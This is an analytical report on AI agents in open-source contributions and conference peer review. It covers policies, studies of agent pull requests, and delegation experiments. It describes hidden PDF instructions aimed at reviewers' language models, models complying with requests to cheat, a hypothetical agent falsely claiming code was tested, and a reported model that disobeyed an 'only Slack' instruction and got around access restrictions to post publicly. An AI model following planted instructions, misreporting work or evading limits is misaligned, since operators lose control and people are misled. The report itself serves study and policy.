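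### The end of curl's bug bounty

A patch contains code that a maintainer can test, but a report of a security flaw may contain only a claim, which the maintainer has to investigate because ignoring a true one could be dangerous. Until February 2026, the curl project, which develops a widely used program for transferring data over the internet, paid rewards known as bug bounties for such reports. It did this through HackerOne, a website that handles security reports for many organisations.

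Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, ended the project's bug bounty on 1 February. According to figures Manita and Amari give from his statement, reports were arriving at roughly eight times the usual rate and none identified a real flaw, whereas historically more than 15 per cent had.

This is extraction in Eghbal's sense, with money as an added incentive. Someone who submits fifty invented vulnerabilities loses very little if all of them fail and gets paid if one is right. Ending the rewards removes that incentive, but it also leaves researchers who find real flaws unpaid. The figures don't show how many of the reports came from unattended agents. A person who pastes a chatbot's answer into a form creates the same work, so a ban on agents alone would not have saved the bounty. LLVM's rule covers both cases because it applies to security reports and requires the sender to read and review them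 first.

### Does the required reading happen?

A rule that somebody must read the code is useful only if people follow it. In *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (2026), Maliha Noushin Raida and Daqing Hou of the Rochester Institute of Technology examined 25,264 pull requests that the coding agents GitHub Copilot, OpenAI Codex and Claude Code had produced for 2,361 projects between May and July 2025. They identified the people involved in each request from its reviews, comments and code changes, and from records of who merged or closed it.

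A single developer both reviewed and modified the agent's work in 78.9 per cent of cases. (The 19,488 pull requests in this group make up 77 per cent of the full set, so the percentage is probably based on a slightly smaller total.) In another 9.8 per cent, one person reviewed the work without changing it. Only about a ninth of cases involved more than one person.

These numbers show that a person was usually present, but "reviewed" may mean very little here. Raida and Hou took their pull requests from a larger collection of 33,596, and *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) reports that only 24.2 per cent of that collection, or about 8,100, received a formal review. Even if all of those were among the 19,488, more than half of that group would have had no formal review. Some of the people whom Raida and Hou count as reviewers probably left a comment or just pressed the merge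 button.

The single developer was often the person who had started the agent. Codex and Claude Code open pull requests through that person's account, so in many of these cases a programmer was using an agent on their own project, with no stranger involved. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that 40.1 per cent of agents' pull requests had their author as the only human reviewer, against 21.5 per cent of people's. One other person reviewed 4.6 per cent of agents' pull requests, compared with 18.7 per cent of people's. A project with one or two members may have nobody else to review the work.

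LLVM's policy first requires contributors to review their own agent's work. If they do this before submitting, the review leaves no trace on GitHub, so neither a missing review comment nor a merge proves whether anyone read the code. LLVM also expects a second person to review the change, and the public record suggests that this second review is often missing elsewhere.

The Rochester study also cannot show whether the new policies work, because its data end in July 2025, before most of them existed. Raida told Help Net Security, for *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents*, that projects merged 81.2 per cent of the pull requests that one person handled and 80.3 per cent of those that several people handled. These similar rates don't establish that a second reader makes no difference, because one person mostly handled new features and groups mostly handled repairs. The study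 did not track how much of the merged code people later had to fix or remove.

Accountability does not depend on anyone having read the code. Chung and Hassan (2026) point out in *Collaborator or Assistant?* that a team may be accountable for a change that no person clearly approved, for example when the project's settings merge it automatically once the tests pass. The team chose those settings, much as MJ Rathbun's operator chose to let the agent answer for itself. Unless a member goes back and reads the change, the team can explain why it trusted the tests but not why the change was right.

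### A maintainer who welcomes AI patches

Miguel de Icaza, who maintains SwiftTerm, a library for building terminal windows in which people type commands to a computer, gives the most encouraging account. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (20 November 2026), he estimates that about 80 per cent of the pull requests he receives involve AI. The early AI fixes he saw in people's private copies of the code were poor. In one copy, somebody had let an autonomous agent try to fix every open issue, and none of the results was worth merging. Over the last year the fixes have improved, and most are now roughly right.

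The maintainer used to receive complaints, which he might read after his children were asleep, and now he receives detailed patches. He thinks each patch shows that a real user ran into a problem and cared enough to send a solution, which he finds more useful than his own list of ideas. This is one maintainer's impression of one library, but he has seven years of submissions to compare. He doesn't mention that his argument doesn't apply to an agent that searches GitHub for open issues. Such an agent hasn't run into a problem, so its patch doesn't give him the information he values most.

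De Icaza has no patience for a contributor he calls a "Promptsplainer", who pastes his objections into a chatbot and pastes back the reply. This contributor approves every message, which would count as having a human in the loop on the crudest definition, but can't explain any of it. LLVM's rule that contributors must answer questions is aimed at this behavior.

He objects to rules that reject code because of how somebody wrote it. His team had made 60 to 80 improvements to its own copy of the game engine Godot. As a test, he submitted one small fix and disclosed that he had used AI. Godot rejected it under its guidelines. He argues that such rules punish honesty, since someone who hadn't disclosed using AI might have got the same fix accepted, and that they keep good fixes from other users. He would accept any contributor who understands the problem, has tested the fix and can discuss it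 in person.

That is close to LLVM's position, and it seems right for an experienced programmer. Godot's maintainers could reply that they have far more submissions and can't interview everyone who claims to understand their code. A rule about where code came from excludes some good patches but lets maintainers decide faster. De Icaza can be generous partly because he pays for AI tools that examine each patch before he reads it, and he concedes that this kind of review is hard to scale when a few maintainers are already overworked.

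### Projects that run their own agents

Other maintainers have stopped accepting outside code while using more agents themselves. *PRs NOT Welcome* (MacManus, 2026) describes Flue, a framework for building agents, which automatically closes every pull request from an outsider and turns it into an issue or a discussion. The drawing tool tldraw also refuses outside pull requests. By late June, the maintainers of Vercel's AI SDK toolkit had over 1,000 open issues and almost 800 pull requests. They set up specialised agents that reproduce a fault, write a fix and review it, after which a person decides whether to merge it. Vercel claims that within four weeks these agents were writing 25 to 35 per cent of the pull requests it merged and closing 70 to 80 per cent of issues.

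Lars Grammel, an engineer at Vercel, says that trust in a particular set-up explains why a project might merge code from its own AI but turn away other people's AI-written code, which can look hypocritical. His team wrote its agent's instructions and has watched it repair a certain kind of fault many times, so they know how far to rely on it. They know nothing about the model, instructions or supervision behind a stranger's patch. If their own agent makes a mistake, the people who have to fix it can also change the agent's instructions. LLVM's council accepted the same arrangement for the Bazel bot.

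*What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) examined 44 documents in which developers and companies took a position on the future of pull requests. Twelve would restrict who may submit them, eleven would replace them with another unit of work, and only one would eliminate human review. Two documents suggest that outsiders send a "prompt request", which contains instructions for an agent instead of finished code. In one of the two, the developer Pedro Piñera proposes letting supporters help pay to run the prompts. The outsider would contribute the idea, and the project would decide whether to have its own agent carry it out.

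A prompt request would spare maintainers from reviewing code of unknown origin. But someone who only sends ideas never has to learn how the software works or defend a change to it in review. LLVM gives new contributors access fairly freely because that is how it has found new maintainers. Those maintainers would also have to supervise any agents the project ran.

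## Reviewing other people's work: when the judgment itself is handed over

When a contributor hands work to an agent, a maintainer can still refuse the result. A reviewer is supposed to be that safeguard, so if the reviewer hands the review to an agent, there may be nobody to catch a mistake before it reaches the author. Conferences choose scientific reviewers whose judgment they trust, and a careless review can keep someone's paper from being published. Reviewers also read papers in confidence, and giving a paper to an agent may breach that confidence.

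The large machine-learning conferences have had to deal with this across thousands of papers. For its 2026 meeting, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) collected 76,139 reviews from 18,054 people. Authors can answer reviews in a written rebuttal, and an area chair, a researcher who oversees a batch of papers, weighs the arguments. Authors don't learn who reviewed them, but the conference knows, so the organisers can find the person behind a bad review, which Shambaugh could not do. Many reviewers also have something to lose, because their own papers are under review.

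### ICML's two policies

In November 2025, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) asked past reviewers about the use of language models in reviewing. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2025) report in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* that about 40 per cent strongly preferred a complete ban and about 30 per cent strongly preferred to allow the models. Around half, as authors, would not let reviewers use a model on their papers. Only 74 of the 500 people asked replied, so the shares are rough, but no single rule would have suited everybody.

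ICML therefore adopted two policies. Policy A prohibits any use of a language model in reviewing, apart from inadvertent use through tools such as search engines and spell checkers. Policy B lets reviewers ask a model to explain concepts, find related research and polish the finished review. Both policies forbid "delegation of judgement and critique", so a Policy B reviewer may not ask for a summary, a list of weaknesses or questions to put to the authors. Authors could insist on Policy A for their papers only if they were willing to review under it too.

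ICML's Policy B lets reviewers use a model to polish their writing, but treats having it form their opinions as delegation. Hacker News would reject a comment polished by a model, whoever had the idea. ICML's rule suits reviewing because authors need sound criticism more than they need the reviewer's own phrasing. But the distinction can be hard to draw. A reviewer may ask, as a clarifying question, whether the third step of a proof follows from the second, and if the model answers "no", it has found a weakness. Agarwal and colleagues concede that they cannot realistically enforce parts of the policy and have to trust reviewers.

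### Hidden phrases and 497 rejected papers

On 18 March 2026 ICML announced that it had rejected 497 papers, about 2 per cent of all submissions, because of how one of each paper's authors had reviewed other people's work. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) explains how ICML caught these reviewers. For each paper under review, the organisers drew two phrases at random from a list of 170,000 and hid an instruction in the PDF, invisible to a human reader, telling any language model to include both in its review. A reviewer who uploaded the paper to a chatbot and pasted in the answer would probably submit both phrases without noticing.

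The chance of drawing any particular pair was below one in ten billion. The organisers put the probability of wrongly flagging at least one Policy A review at 0.0001. A person also read every flagged review to exclude reviewers who had found the hidden instruction and were only reporting it.

ICML caught 795 reviews this way, written by 506 people working under Policy A. All of them had accepted the ban, because ICML assigned that policy only to reviewers who chose it or said they would accept either policy. ICML deleted the 795 reviews and removed 51 people as reviewers because more than half of their reviews contained the phrases. Anyone submitting a paper to ICML must also nominate one of its authors as a reviewer, and ICML rejected the paper if that person was among those caught. It rejected 497 papers because of 398 reviewers. The other 108 had not been nominated for any paper.

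The 795 reviews were about 1 per cent of the total, but that figure understates how often people broke the ban. The total includes reviews under Policy B, where ICML took no action. The trick was also publicly known for almost the whole review period, and some models ignored the instruction.

The punishment was harsh on co-authors. A student could lose a publication because a supervisor had pasted in a chatbot's review of somebody else's paper. The penalty was still milder than the rules allowed, since ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* lets the organisers reject every paper on which a negligent reviewer is an author. Penalising colleagues probably deters people better than deleting a review, but ICML might have spared some innocent co-authors by barring the reviewer from submitting the following year.

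The phrases don't show who judged the paper. A reviewer could have written every criticism herself and then asked a chatbot, with the PDF attached, to tidy her English. Agarwal and colleagues say they aren't judging the quality of the flagged reviews or the reviewers' intentions. They punished people for breaking an explicit promise, which is much easier to defend than punishing them for a failure of judgment that nobody had shown.

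### How many reviews did models write?

ICLR's rules for 2026 did not ban models outright, but they required reviewers to disclose any use of a model and made them responsible for what it wrote. Reviewers could get help with grammar and clarity, but one who had a model write the whole review risked a penalty if the review contained falsehoods or if using the model exposed a confidential paper.

Some authors hid instructions in their papers telling any model to write a positive review. If a reviewer's model followed these instructions, ICLR would hold both the author and the reviewer accountable for collusion. "Negligence" would describe the reviewer's conduct better, because the reviewer had never been in touch with the author or agreed to anything. But ICLR was right to hold the reviewer responsible for the result, as LLVM does with contributors whose models copy somebody else's code.

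In November 2025 a company that sells software for detecting AI text examined ICLR's reviews, which are public. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) reports that the software classified 15,899 reviews, or 21 per cent, as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half of the reviews. To measure the software's errors, Emi ran it on reviews from 2022. It classified none of those as fully AI-generated and about one in 10,000 as heavily edited by AI.

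That test shows that the software rarely mistakes a person's unaided prose for a model's, but not how it handles a person's review that a model has polished, which ICLR allowed. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (Saha, Juneja and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 3,499 reviews from 2017 or earlier and tens of thousands of variants made with models. (One of the researchers, Nihar Shah, was also ICML's scientific integrity chair.) The table gives results for the two commercial detectors when the AI text came from newer models and more varied prompts.

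| How the review was written | Pangram labelled it AI | GPTZero labelled it AI |
|---|---|---|
| A person wrote it alone | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| A person wrote it and a model polished it | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| A model expanded a person's main points | 92.6% | 89.4% |
| A model wrote it from the paper and the guidelines | 97.0% | 96.0% |

Mislabelling of carefully polished reviews cannot explain most of Emi's figure. Even if people had written all 76,139 of ICLR's reviews and had a model polish them, an error rate of 3.1 per cent would have produced only about 2,400 false labels. The third row of the table matters more, because a reviewer who reads a paper, lists five objections and has a model write them up will almost always get the same label as one who never opened the paper. Saha and colleagues also found that models asked only to polish a review sometimes added their own criticisms, particularly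 if the reviewer attached the paper. Pangram labelled around a fifth of such loosely polished reviews as AI.

The 21 per cent is therefore a fair estimate of how many reviews consisted mainly of a model's text, but it doesn't show how many reviewers let a model judge the paper. Emi argues that many did, because reviews with more AI involvement gave higher scores, which would be odd if reviewers used models only to phrase their own opinions. This is suggestive, but the reviewers who rely most on a model may also be those who know the subject least and hesitate to mark a paper down.

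On 19 November, the day after Emi published the estimate, ICLR warned that reviewers who had posted very poor reviews could have their own papers rejected. It ran two detectors on every review and told area chairs when both had classified one as entirely AI-generated. The area chairs considered this when deciding whether the review was bad. In its retrospective, ICLR said that reviewers who repeatedly write low-quality reviews will be removed from the reviewer pool, but it mentioned no papers rejected because of an author's reviewing.

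ICLR's approach protects a reviewer who used a model to write up sound objections, but also one who judged nothing and whose model happened to produce a plausible review. ICML's hidden phrases can catch the second kind of reviewer, but only a careless one, and they can't be used to distinguish a model's opinion, which Policy B forbids, from polishing, which it allows. Detectors don't solve this either. Saha and colleagues calculate that an error rate of 3 per cent could produce 2,250 false accusations at a conference with 75,000 reviews. For now, a rule that permits polishing and forbids delegation depends mostly on reviewers' honesty.

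### Feedback that leaves the verdict alone

ICLR had already tried a use of AI that didn't require reviewers to hide anything. At its 2025 conference, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, 2025) tested a program that commented on reviews instead of papers. They randomly divided the papers into three groups, in which none, half or all of the reviews were to receive feedback. About an hour after a reviewer submitted a review, the program checked it for vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks.

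The program used five runs of a model. Two drafted suggestions separately, one merged them, one removed anything wrong or trivial, and one formatted what remained. The program posted the suggestions only if they passed automated tests. It was not given the reviewer's scores and was not supposed to add new ideas. Only the reviewer and the organisers could see the feedback, and the reviewer could ignore it.

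The program posted feedback on 18,946 reviews. Reviewers then revised 26.6 per cent of these, against 9.4 per cent in the control group, and the revised reviews grew by 80 words on average. Longer reviews aren't necessarily better, so two AI researchers compared 100 revised reviews with their earlier versions without knowing which was which. They preferred the revised version 89 times. The sample came only from reviewers who had adopted most of the suggestions, so the result suggests the advice was good when people took it but doesn't show that the average review improved that much.

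Average scores changed no more with feedback than without it, and the small difference in acceptance rates (32.3 per cent against 30.8) was not statistically significant. This is roughly what one would hope for from assistance. Reviewers did explain themselves better, and authors wrote rebuttals that were 6 per cent longer.

Still, one example in the study shows how assistance can turn into delegation. A reviewer had complained that a method for classifying images had not been tried on other visual tasks. The program suggested asking how the method might be adapted to them and what challenges would arise. The reviewer copied both questions into the review word for word. The complaint was the reviewer's own, but the authors had to answer two questions that a model had written. ICML's Policy B would have forbidden the reviewer to ask the program for those questions.

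The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) designed a bolder trial for 2026. It randomly assigns consenting reviewers to work without AI, with a model and little guidance, or with a model and structured guidance. Authors must also consent, and the conference supplies the model. Area chairs assess the reviews without knowing which method produced them. NeurIPS forbids reviewers to use any model or agent in its datasets and evaluations track, which is not part of the trial.

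### Review comments on code

Software projects have begun to write similar rules for code review. LLVM's and matplotlib's restrictions on agents, for example, also apply to review comments. These rules protect contributors as well as maintainers, because a review comment creates work for someone else.

Suppose Ana submits a change to a library, and a stranger's agent comments that her function will fail if two parts of a program call it at the same time. The agent asks her to add a lock, which makes one caller wait for the other. Ana isn't sure the lock is necessary, but if she ignores the comment, a maintainer may think she has left a bug unfixed. She spends the evening adding it. The next day the maintainer asks her to take it out, because the library never allows two calls at once and the lock slows it down.

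A human reviewer could have made the same mistake. But Ana could have asked that person why the lock was needed, and they would have had to defend the request or withdraw it. The agent can answer too, but it may back down as readily as Marta's did, and its operator may not be reading. The agent can also make the same demand on every open pull request in a morning. People who submit papers face a similar burden. Emi mentions an ICLR author who reported receiving 40 AI-generated questions in a single review.

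Programs have made demands on contributors for years. An automated check may reject Ana's change because a line is too long, even though nobody has looked at the line. This seldom feels unfair, because a maintainer chose the limit, can explain it and can make an exception. When a stranger's agent reviews her change, Ana is expected to respond, but nobody in the project has decided that she should or feels able to excuse her.

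A project that runs its own reviewing agent can avoid this by saying that Ana may ignore its comments unless a maintainer endorses them. The feedback program at ICLR worked similarly, since reviewers could leave its suggestions unanswered without penalty. Ana and the maintainer lose nothing by treating the agent's comment as a tip, because either of them can run the code to confirm a real fault.

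### If the agent were as accurate as a person

The first argument for handing over reviews is that there are too few reviewers. ICLR's submissions rose from 11,603 in 2025 to 19,525 in 2026. The blog post *ICML 2026 Area Chair Experience* describes having to handle 16 papers, more than ever before, partly at weekends. Thakkar and colleagues' program checked each review in about a minute for about 50 cents, whereas a volunteer may need most of a day to read a paper properly.

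Human reviewers are also inconsistent. In 2014, two committees reviewing the same NeurIPS papers disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Liang, Zhang and colleagues compared the points that GPT-4, a model from 2023, raised about papers with those raised by human reviewers. For ICLR papers, the overlap averaged 39 per cent, slightly more than the 35 per cent between two human reviewers. Overlap doesn't prove that a criticism is right, but a model that raises many of the same points as an expert is producing more than filler.

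Critics respond that a reviewer who uploads a paper may expose confidential work, that models tend to give generous scores, and that nobody can properly question the reviewer afterwards. The LessWrong post *AI's latest casualty* argues that peer review breaks down once judgment is "no longer traceable". ICML could in fact trace every flagged review to a named person, which is how it punished the reviewers. But the reviews lacked what this report calls answerability, because the reviewers could not give reasons for criticisms they had never made.

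If a model judged papers as accurately as a typical reviewer, the complaint about generous scores would disappear. Confidentiality would remain a problem, because accuracy doesn't affect where a paper's text is sent, but a conference could largely solve it by supplying a secure model and asking authors for consent.

Correlated errors would also remain. If three reviewers each judge 80 per cent of papers correctly and make unrelated mistakes, a majority of them will be right about 90 per cent of the time. If all three submit the verdict of the same, equally accurate model, the majority will be right only 80 per cent of the time. A model's consistency is attractive when it reviews a single paper twice, but across a conference it means that authors whose work the model misjudges can't get a second opinion. Using several models would help if they made different mistakes.

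Authors could also exploit a shared model by hiding a request for a high score in their papers. ICML's own hidden instruction worked because most models followed such an instruction more than 80 per cent of the time in tests. Models may be less likely to follow a request for a high score than one to include two harmless phrases, but a conference that relied on one model would have to be confident of this.

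If the agent were accurate, having no person to question would matter less, because the agent could usually explain its criticisms and an area chair who had read the paper could overrule it. The authors would need to know that the area chair had actually read the paper, since someone must be able to admit that a criticism was wrong and change the decision.

The objection to secret delegation would hold even if models could replace human judgment. Emi relays an argument from the economist Alex Imas that, in that case, conferences should automate reviewing. They could do so openly and cheaply, and authors could decide whether to submit. A conference that asks a volunteer instead is asking for that person's own opinion of the paper. A reviewer who submits a model's verdict as their own has not given that opinion, even if the verdict is correct.

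## Does an agent do what its operator would have done? Experiments and developers' rules

A reviewer who pastes in a model's verdict can read it first, but an operator who leaves an agent running may not know what it has said, and can only report afterwards what they would have wanted. MJ Rathbun's operator denied wanting an attack, and Bryan Jacobs said he had no particular articles in mind, but nobody could test either statement. In an experiment, researchers can record what people do themselves, what they ask an agent to do, and what the agent then does.

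### Asking for a lie without telling one

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, used a game that gave people a small reason to lie. Participants watched ten rolls of a die on a screen and reported each result, earning one US cent for a reported 1, two cents for a 2, and so on up to six. Everyone saw the same ten rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported ten sixes earned 60.

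In the first study, the researchers randomly divided 597 people into four groups. One group reported the rolls themselves. The other three groups had to leave the reporting to a simple program, and each instructed it in a different way.

- *Explicit rules.* The participant entered the number to report for each face of the die. Anyone who wanted to cheat had to write, in effect, "if it shows 1, report 6".
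- *Example data.* The participant trained the program by choosing one of three sets of past reports. In one set the reports matched the rolls, in another they were sometimes too high, and in the last they were always six.
- *A general goal.* The participant set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". The program then raised the reported numbers until their total reached the level the dial called for.

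The table shows how many participants were completely honest, either in their own reports or in what they asked of the program.

| Who reported, and on what instructions | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| The participant, with no program | about 95% |
| A program following explicit rules | about 75% |
| A program trained on example data | about 50% |
| A program with a general goal | about 15% |

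A second study of 801 people let the program groups choose between delegating and reporting the rolls themselves. About half of each group delegated, and their rates of honesty were almost the same as in the first study. The first study is better evidence that the form of instruction caused the difference, because nobody in it could choose whether to delegate.

Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by the discomfort of seeing oneself as dishonest. Someone who enters "if it shows 1, report 6" has written down the lie. Turning a dial towards profit also brings in extra money, but the person has only expressed a preference, and the program works out which numbers to change. A vague goal therefore lets people profit from something they would not do themselves and would be embarrassed to ask for.

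The 15 per cent includes only participants who kept the dial at the accuracy end, because the researchers counted moving it even one notch as partial cheating. Some people who chose a middle setting may have seen it as a reasonable compromise, not a request for false reports. But the result held when the researchers relabelled the ends of the dial, and again when they compared the numbers reported instead of counting cheats. Honesty also fell from 95 to 75 per cent when people had to spell out every false report. The researchers had not expected this drop, which suggests that some people will instruct a program to lie when they would not lie themselves.

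Something similar could easily happen in an open-source project. Suppose a student who wants a programming job tells an agent, "Get as many of my pull requests merged as you can." A maintainer asks whether anyone has tested a change on Windows, and the agent replies that it works there, although nobody has tested it. The student would not have written that reply or told the agent to lie about testing. But the merged pull request goes on the student's record, and if the student doesn't read the agent's replies, they may never find out why the maintainer accepted it.

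The die-roll experiment is about people who benefit from what a vague instruction leaves out. It explains less about the attack on Shambaugh, from which the operator gained nothing they had asked for. An operator may also be vague because they haven't thought about what could happen. The experiment doesn't test for that, because everyone in the game can see how to earn more.

### When the agent could refuse

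Because operators instruct agents in writing rather than with a dial, a third study asked 390 people to write instructions in their own words, one for a human agent and one for a language model, and also to report the rolls themselves. By the writers' own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, close to the figure for explicit rules. Independent readers who saw only the texts put the share at 40 per cent. Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025) quotes one participant who told the agent to do what it thought was right, then added, "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad".

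People who wrote instructions did not ask models to cheat more than they asked other people to. Instructions in ordinary language also led to much less cheating than the dial did, probably because the task was so narrow. An instruction about how to report ten die rolls almost has to mention the reports. An instruction like "help out with the open-source projects I use" is much closer to the dial, because it gives the program an aim and leaves it to choose every action.

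The larger difference was in how people and AI models responded to instructions to cheat. Köbis and colleagues recruited 975 people to carry out the instructions and paid them five cents for each report that matched what the writer had wanted. They also gave the instructions to GPT-4. Both the people and GPT-4 nearly always followed instructions to be honest. When told to cheat as much as possible, about half of the people reported honestly, even though this cost them money. In a later test, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98 per cent of such requests and Llama 3.3 with 79 per cent.

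The researchers then repeated the comparison with a tax task. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and declared their income, and 35 per cent of what they declared went to the Red Cross. Across the two tasks, people carried out roughly 25 to 40 per cent of the requests for full cheating. The models carried out about 95 per cent in the die task and about 60 per cent in the tax task, perhaps because tax evasion is a familiar wrong and misreporting a die roll is not. The writers did intend slightly more cheating from a model in the tax task, where on average they wanted it to declare 82.9 per cent of their income, compared with 85.0 per cent for a human agent.

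A person hired to handle an operator's correspondence might decline to write something false or cruel, a safeguard the operator may never notice. These results suggest that an agent provides much less of this protection. All four models are now old, though, and their successors may well behave differently. The findings about dials and rules do not depend on the models, because the program in those studies was a few lines of arithmetic.

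The researchers also tested three warnings. The first was a general reminder that dishonesty and harm violate fairness and integrity, the second stated that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and the third prohibited misreporting die rolls under any circumstances. They placed each warning either in the system-level instructions, which a company writes and users don't see, or at the end of the participant's own message. The outright ban at the end of the message worked best for every model. GPT-4 mostly stopped cheating under all six combinations of warning and placement, but in the die-roll task the three newer models mostly kept cheating under every combination except that one. In the tax task, the milder warnings also worked for most models if they came at the end of the message.

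This suggests that a general appeal to good behaviour is not enough. Somebody has to foresee the particular misconduct and forbid it, and the ban works best in the message controlled by the person who may want the misconduct. The one real rule in MJ Rathbun's persona file was a general appeal of this kind, and nothing in the file forbade writing about maintainers.

Delegation can also make people behave better. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes a game in which group members must pay enough into a common fund to avoid a shared loss. People acted more for the group's benefit when artificial agents played for them. One possible reason is that a person who sets an agent's strategy in advance cannot withdraw in anger when somebody else pays too little. An agent with a fixed and sensible instruction might likewise respond more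 calmly in a code review than its operator would.

### Predicting one person's answers

In the die-roll game, the agent could see the right answer and only had to decide whether to report it. An agent that argues on someone's behalf must instead work out what that person would say about a point they may never have discussed. Researchers call a model that imitates a particular person a digital twin, and they test it by comparing its answers with the person's own.

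A twin can score well in such a test without knowing much about the person. Marta, the list member whose agent conceded an argument about quoting public posts, might agree with most of the list on sixteen of twenty questions about research ethics. A program that always gives the majority's answer would match her 80 per cent of the time without using anything she wrote. It would be wrong on the four questions where she disagrees with the majority, which are the ones where the list has most to learn from her.

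Park and colleagues tried to do better by giving a model transcripts of two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans (*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, 2024). The model then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire about American life and opinions, as each person would. It matched people's answers 85 per cent as well as they matched their own when they retook the survey two weeks later. The share of answers it got right was therefore lower than 85 per cent, because people do not repeat all their own answers. If someone repeats 80 per cent of them, for example, a model that does 85 per cent as well matches 68 per cent.

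In a broader and less encouraging test, Peng, Toubia and colleagues (2025) compared people with their digital twins in 19 studies covering 164 outcomes. The correlation between a person's answers and the twin's averaged only about 0.2, which means that the twins' answers accounted for about 4 per cent of the variation between people. Detailed information about people helped the model predict how they would rank against each other, but did little to help it predict each person's exact answer.

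*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) shows that a model can have a low average error without predicting individuals well. The study gave models text that people had written and asked them to complete a personality questionnaire as those people would. Many of the models had a low average error, but their answers stayed close to what people in general would say. If most people score between 3 and 4 on a five-point scale of sociability, a model that predicts 3.5 for everybody will be off by at most half a point for most of them, but it will give the same score to a recluse and to someone who throws a party every week. The study found clear signs of individual prediction in only a few combinations of model and trait. GPT-4 did best, but even it had limited success.

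These studies use questions with a fixed set of answers. In a discussion, the number of possible replies is unlimited, and the best one depends on what somebody has just said. A twin that predicted Marta's survey answers well might still fail to predict her response to Tom's point about abusive posts, since she may not have had a view on it until she read it. She might even have changed her mind after reading it. An agent that defended her old opinion would then misrepresent her, even if it matched everything she had written.

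People are also inconsistent, so "what the operator would have done" sometimes has no definite answer. Someone who gives one answer to a question and a different one two weeks later can't fairly complain that an agent chose the first, unless the agent presented it as a considered position. When a person speaks for herself, others learn which answer she is now prepared to defend, which they can't learn from even an accurate prediction.

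### Forty acts at 95 per cent

Suppose a much better agent than any of these, whose every act has a 95 per cent chance of matching what its operator would have wanted. The operator leaves it alone for a weekend, and it posts forty comments and pull requests. If each act is independent of the others, the chance that all forty match is 0.95 multiplied by itself forty times:

0.95^40 ≈ 0.13

So there is about a 13 per cent chance that all forty of the agent's acts over the weekend will match what the operator would have chosen. On average, two will not. For an even chance that all forty match, the agent would need to be right about 98.3 per cent of the time, and for a 95 per cent chance, about 99.9 per cent.

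An agent's mistakes are rarely independent, because they often have a common cause, such as a line in its persona file or a wrong idea of what the operator wants. In the extreme case, where one misunderstanding would affect every act, there is a 95 per cent chance that all forty acts match and a 5 per cent chance that none does. The average number of unwanted acts per weekend is still two, but they all fall in about one weekend in twenty. In an intermediate case, the agent works on eight projects, posts five times in each, and either understands a project or doesn't. The chance that all forty acts match is then 0.95^8, or about 66 per cent.

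Correlation between errors also matters to the people who receive the posts. If errors are scattered, forty maintainers might see two odd comments between them and ignore them, but if errors have a common cause, one maintainer may get five bad comments in a row, or all forty may get the same one. One error can also lead to another, because an agent reads its own earlier posts and the replies to them before it writes again.

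Suppose the operator reads ten of the forty posts, chosen at random, before they go out, and corrects any that are wrong. If errors are independent, this raises the chance that all forty are right from 13 to 21 per cent (0.95^30), a small gain for the effort. Reading the sample after the weekend is no better. If exactly two of the forty posts are wrong, the operator has a 44 per cent chance of finding at least one of them.

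Reading a sample of an agent's posts is far more useful for catching errors with a common cause than for catching isolated ones. If the agent has misunderstood its job and every post is wrong for the same reason, an operator who reads one on Friday evening can stop the other thirty-nine. But reading a few posts early is unlikely to turn up a single remark that the operator would be ashamed of.

The calculation's greatest weakness is that it gives every act equal weight, so a clumsy commit message and a published attack on a volunteer each count as one mismatch. An operator with only half an hour would do better to skip the routine corrections and read every reply the agent makes to someone who has objected to something. MJ Rathbun's operator did the opposite and told the agent to handle maintainers' comments on its own.

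### What fills the space

When the operator's instructions don't cover a situation, what the agent does may depend on its persona file, its model's training, or a text it comes across while working. In MJ Rathbun's case, the operator had not written the whole persona file. Training is presumably why an agent told to write about interesting things chose AI safety.

A case that OpenAI reported in July 2026, in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, belongs to the last kind. According to OpenAI, staff were testing a model built to work alone for long periods. They had it work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's chat program. The contest's instructions were to submit results as a pull request on GitHub. The model followed those instead, and got around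 restrictions that should have kept it from reaching outside sites. Earlier models had run into the same restrictions and given up on the pull request.

The word "only" made the operator's instruction unambiguous, but the model gave more weight to a stranger's text that described how to finish the job. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs. An agent may therefore keep to a limit on Friday evening and break it on Sunday. The calculation above doesn't account for this because it uses a constant 95 per cent.

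The contribution was good. OpenAI quickly closed the pull request, but other contestants had already seen the method, and several later records cite it. Nobody in the contest seems to have had reason to object, but OpenAI did, because its agent had published its work after being told not to. A contribution can benefit a community even if the operator didn't authorise it, and reviewing the code alone would not have shown that this one was unauthorised.

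OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions, because each step can look acceptable while the steps together produce a result the user would not have approved. The same problem affects any scheme in which a person approves actions one at a time. An operator might approve a search of a maintainer's past contributions, then a draft blog post about open source, then an update to the blog, without noticing what the three would amount to.

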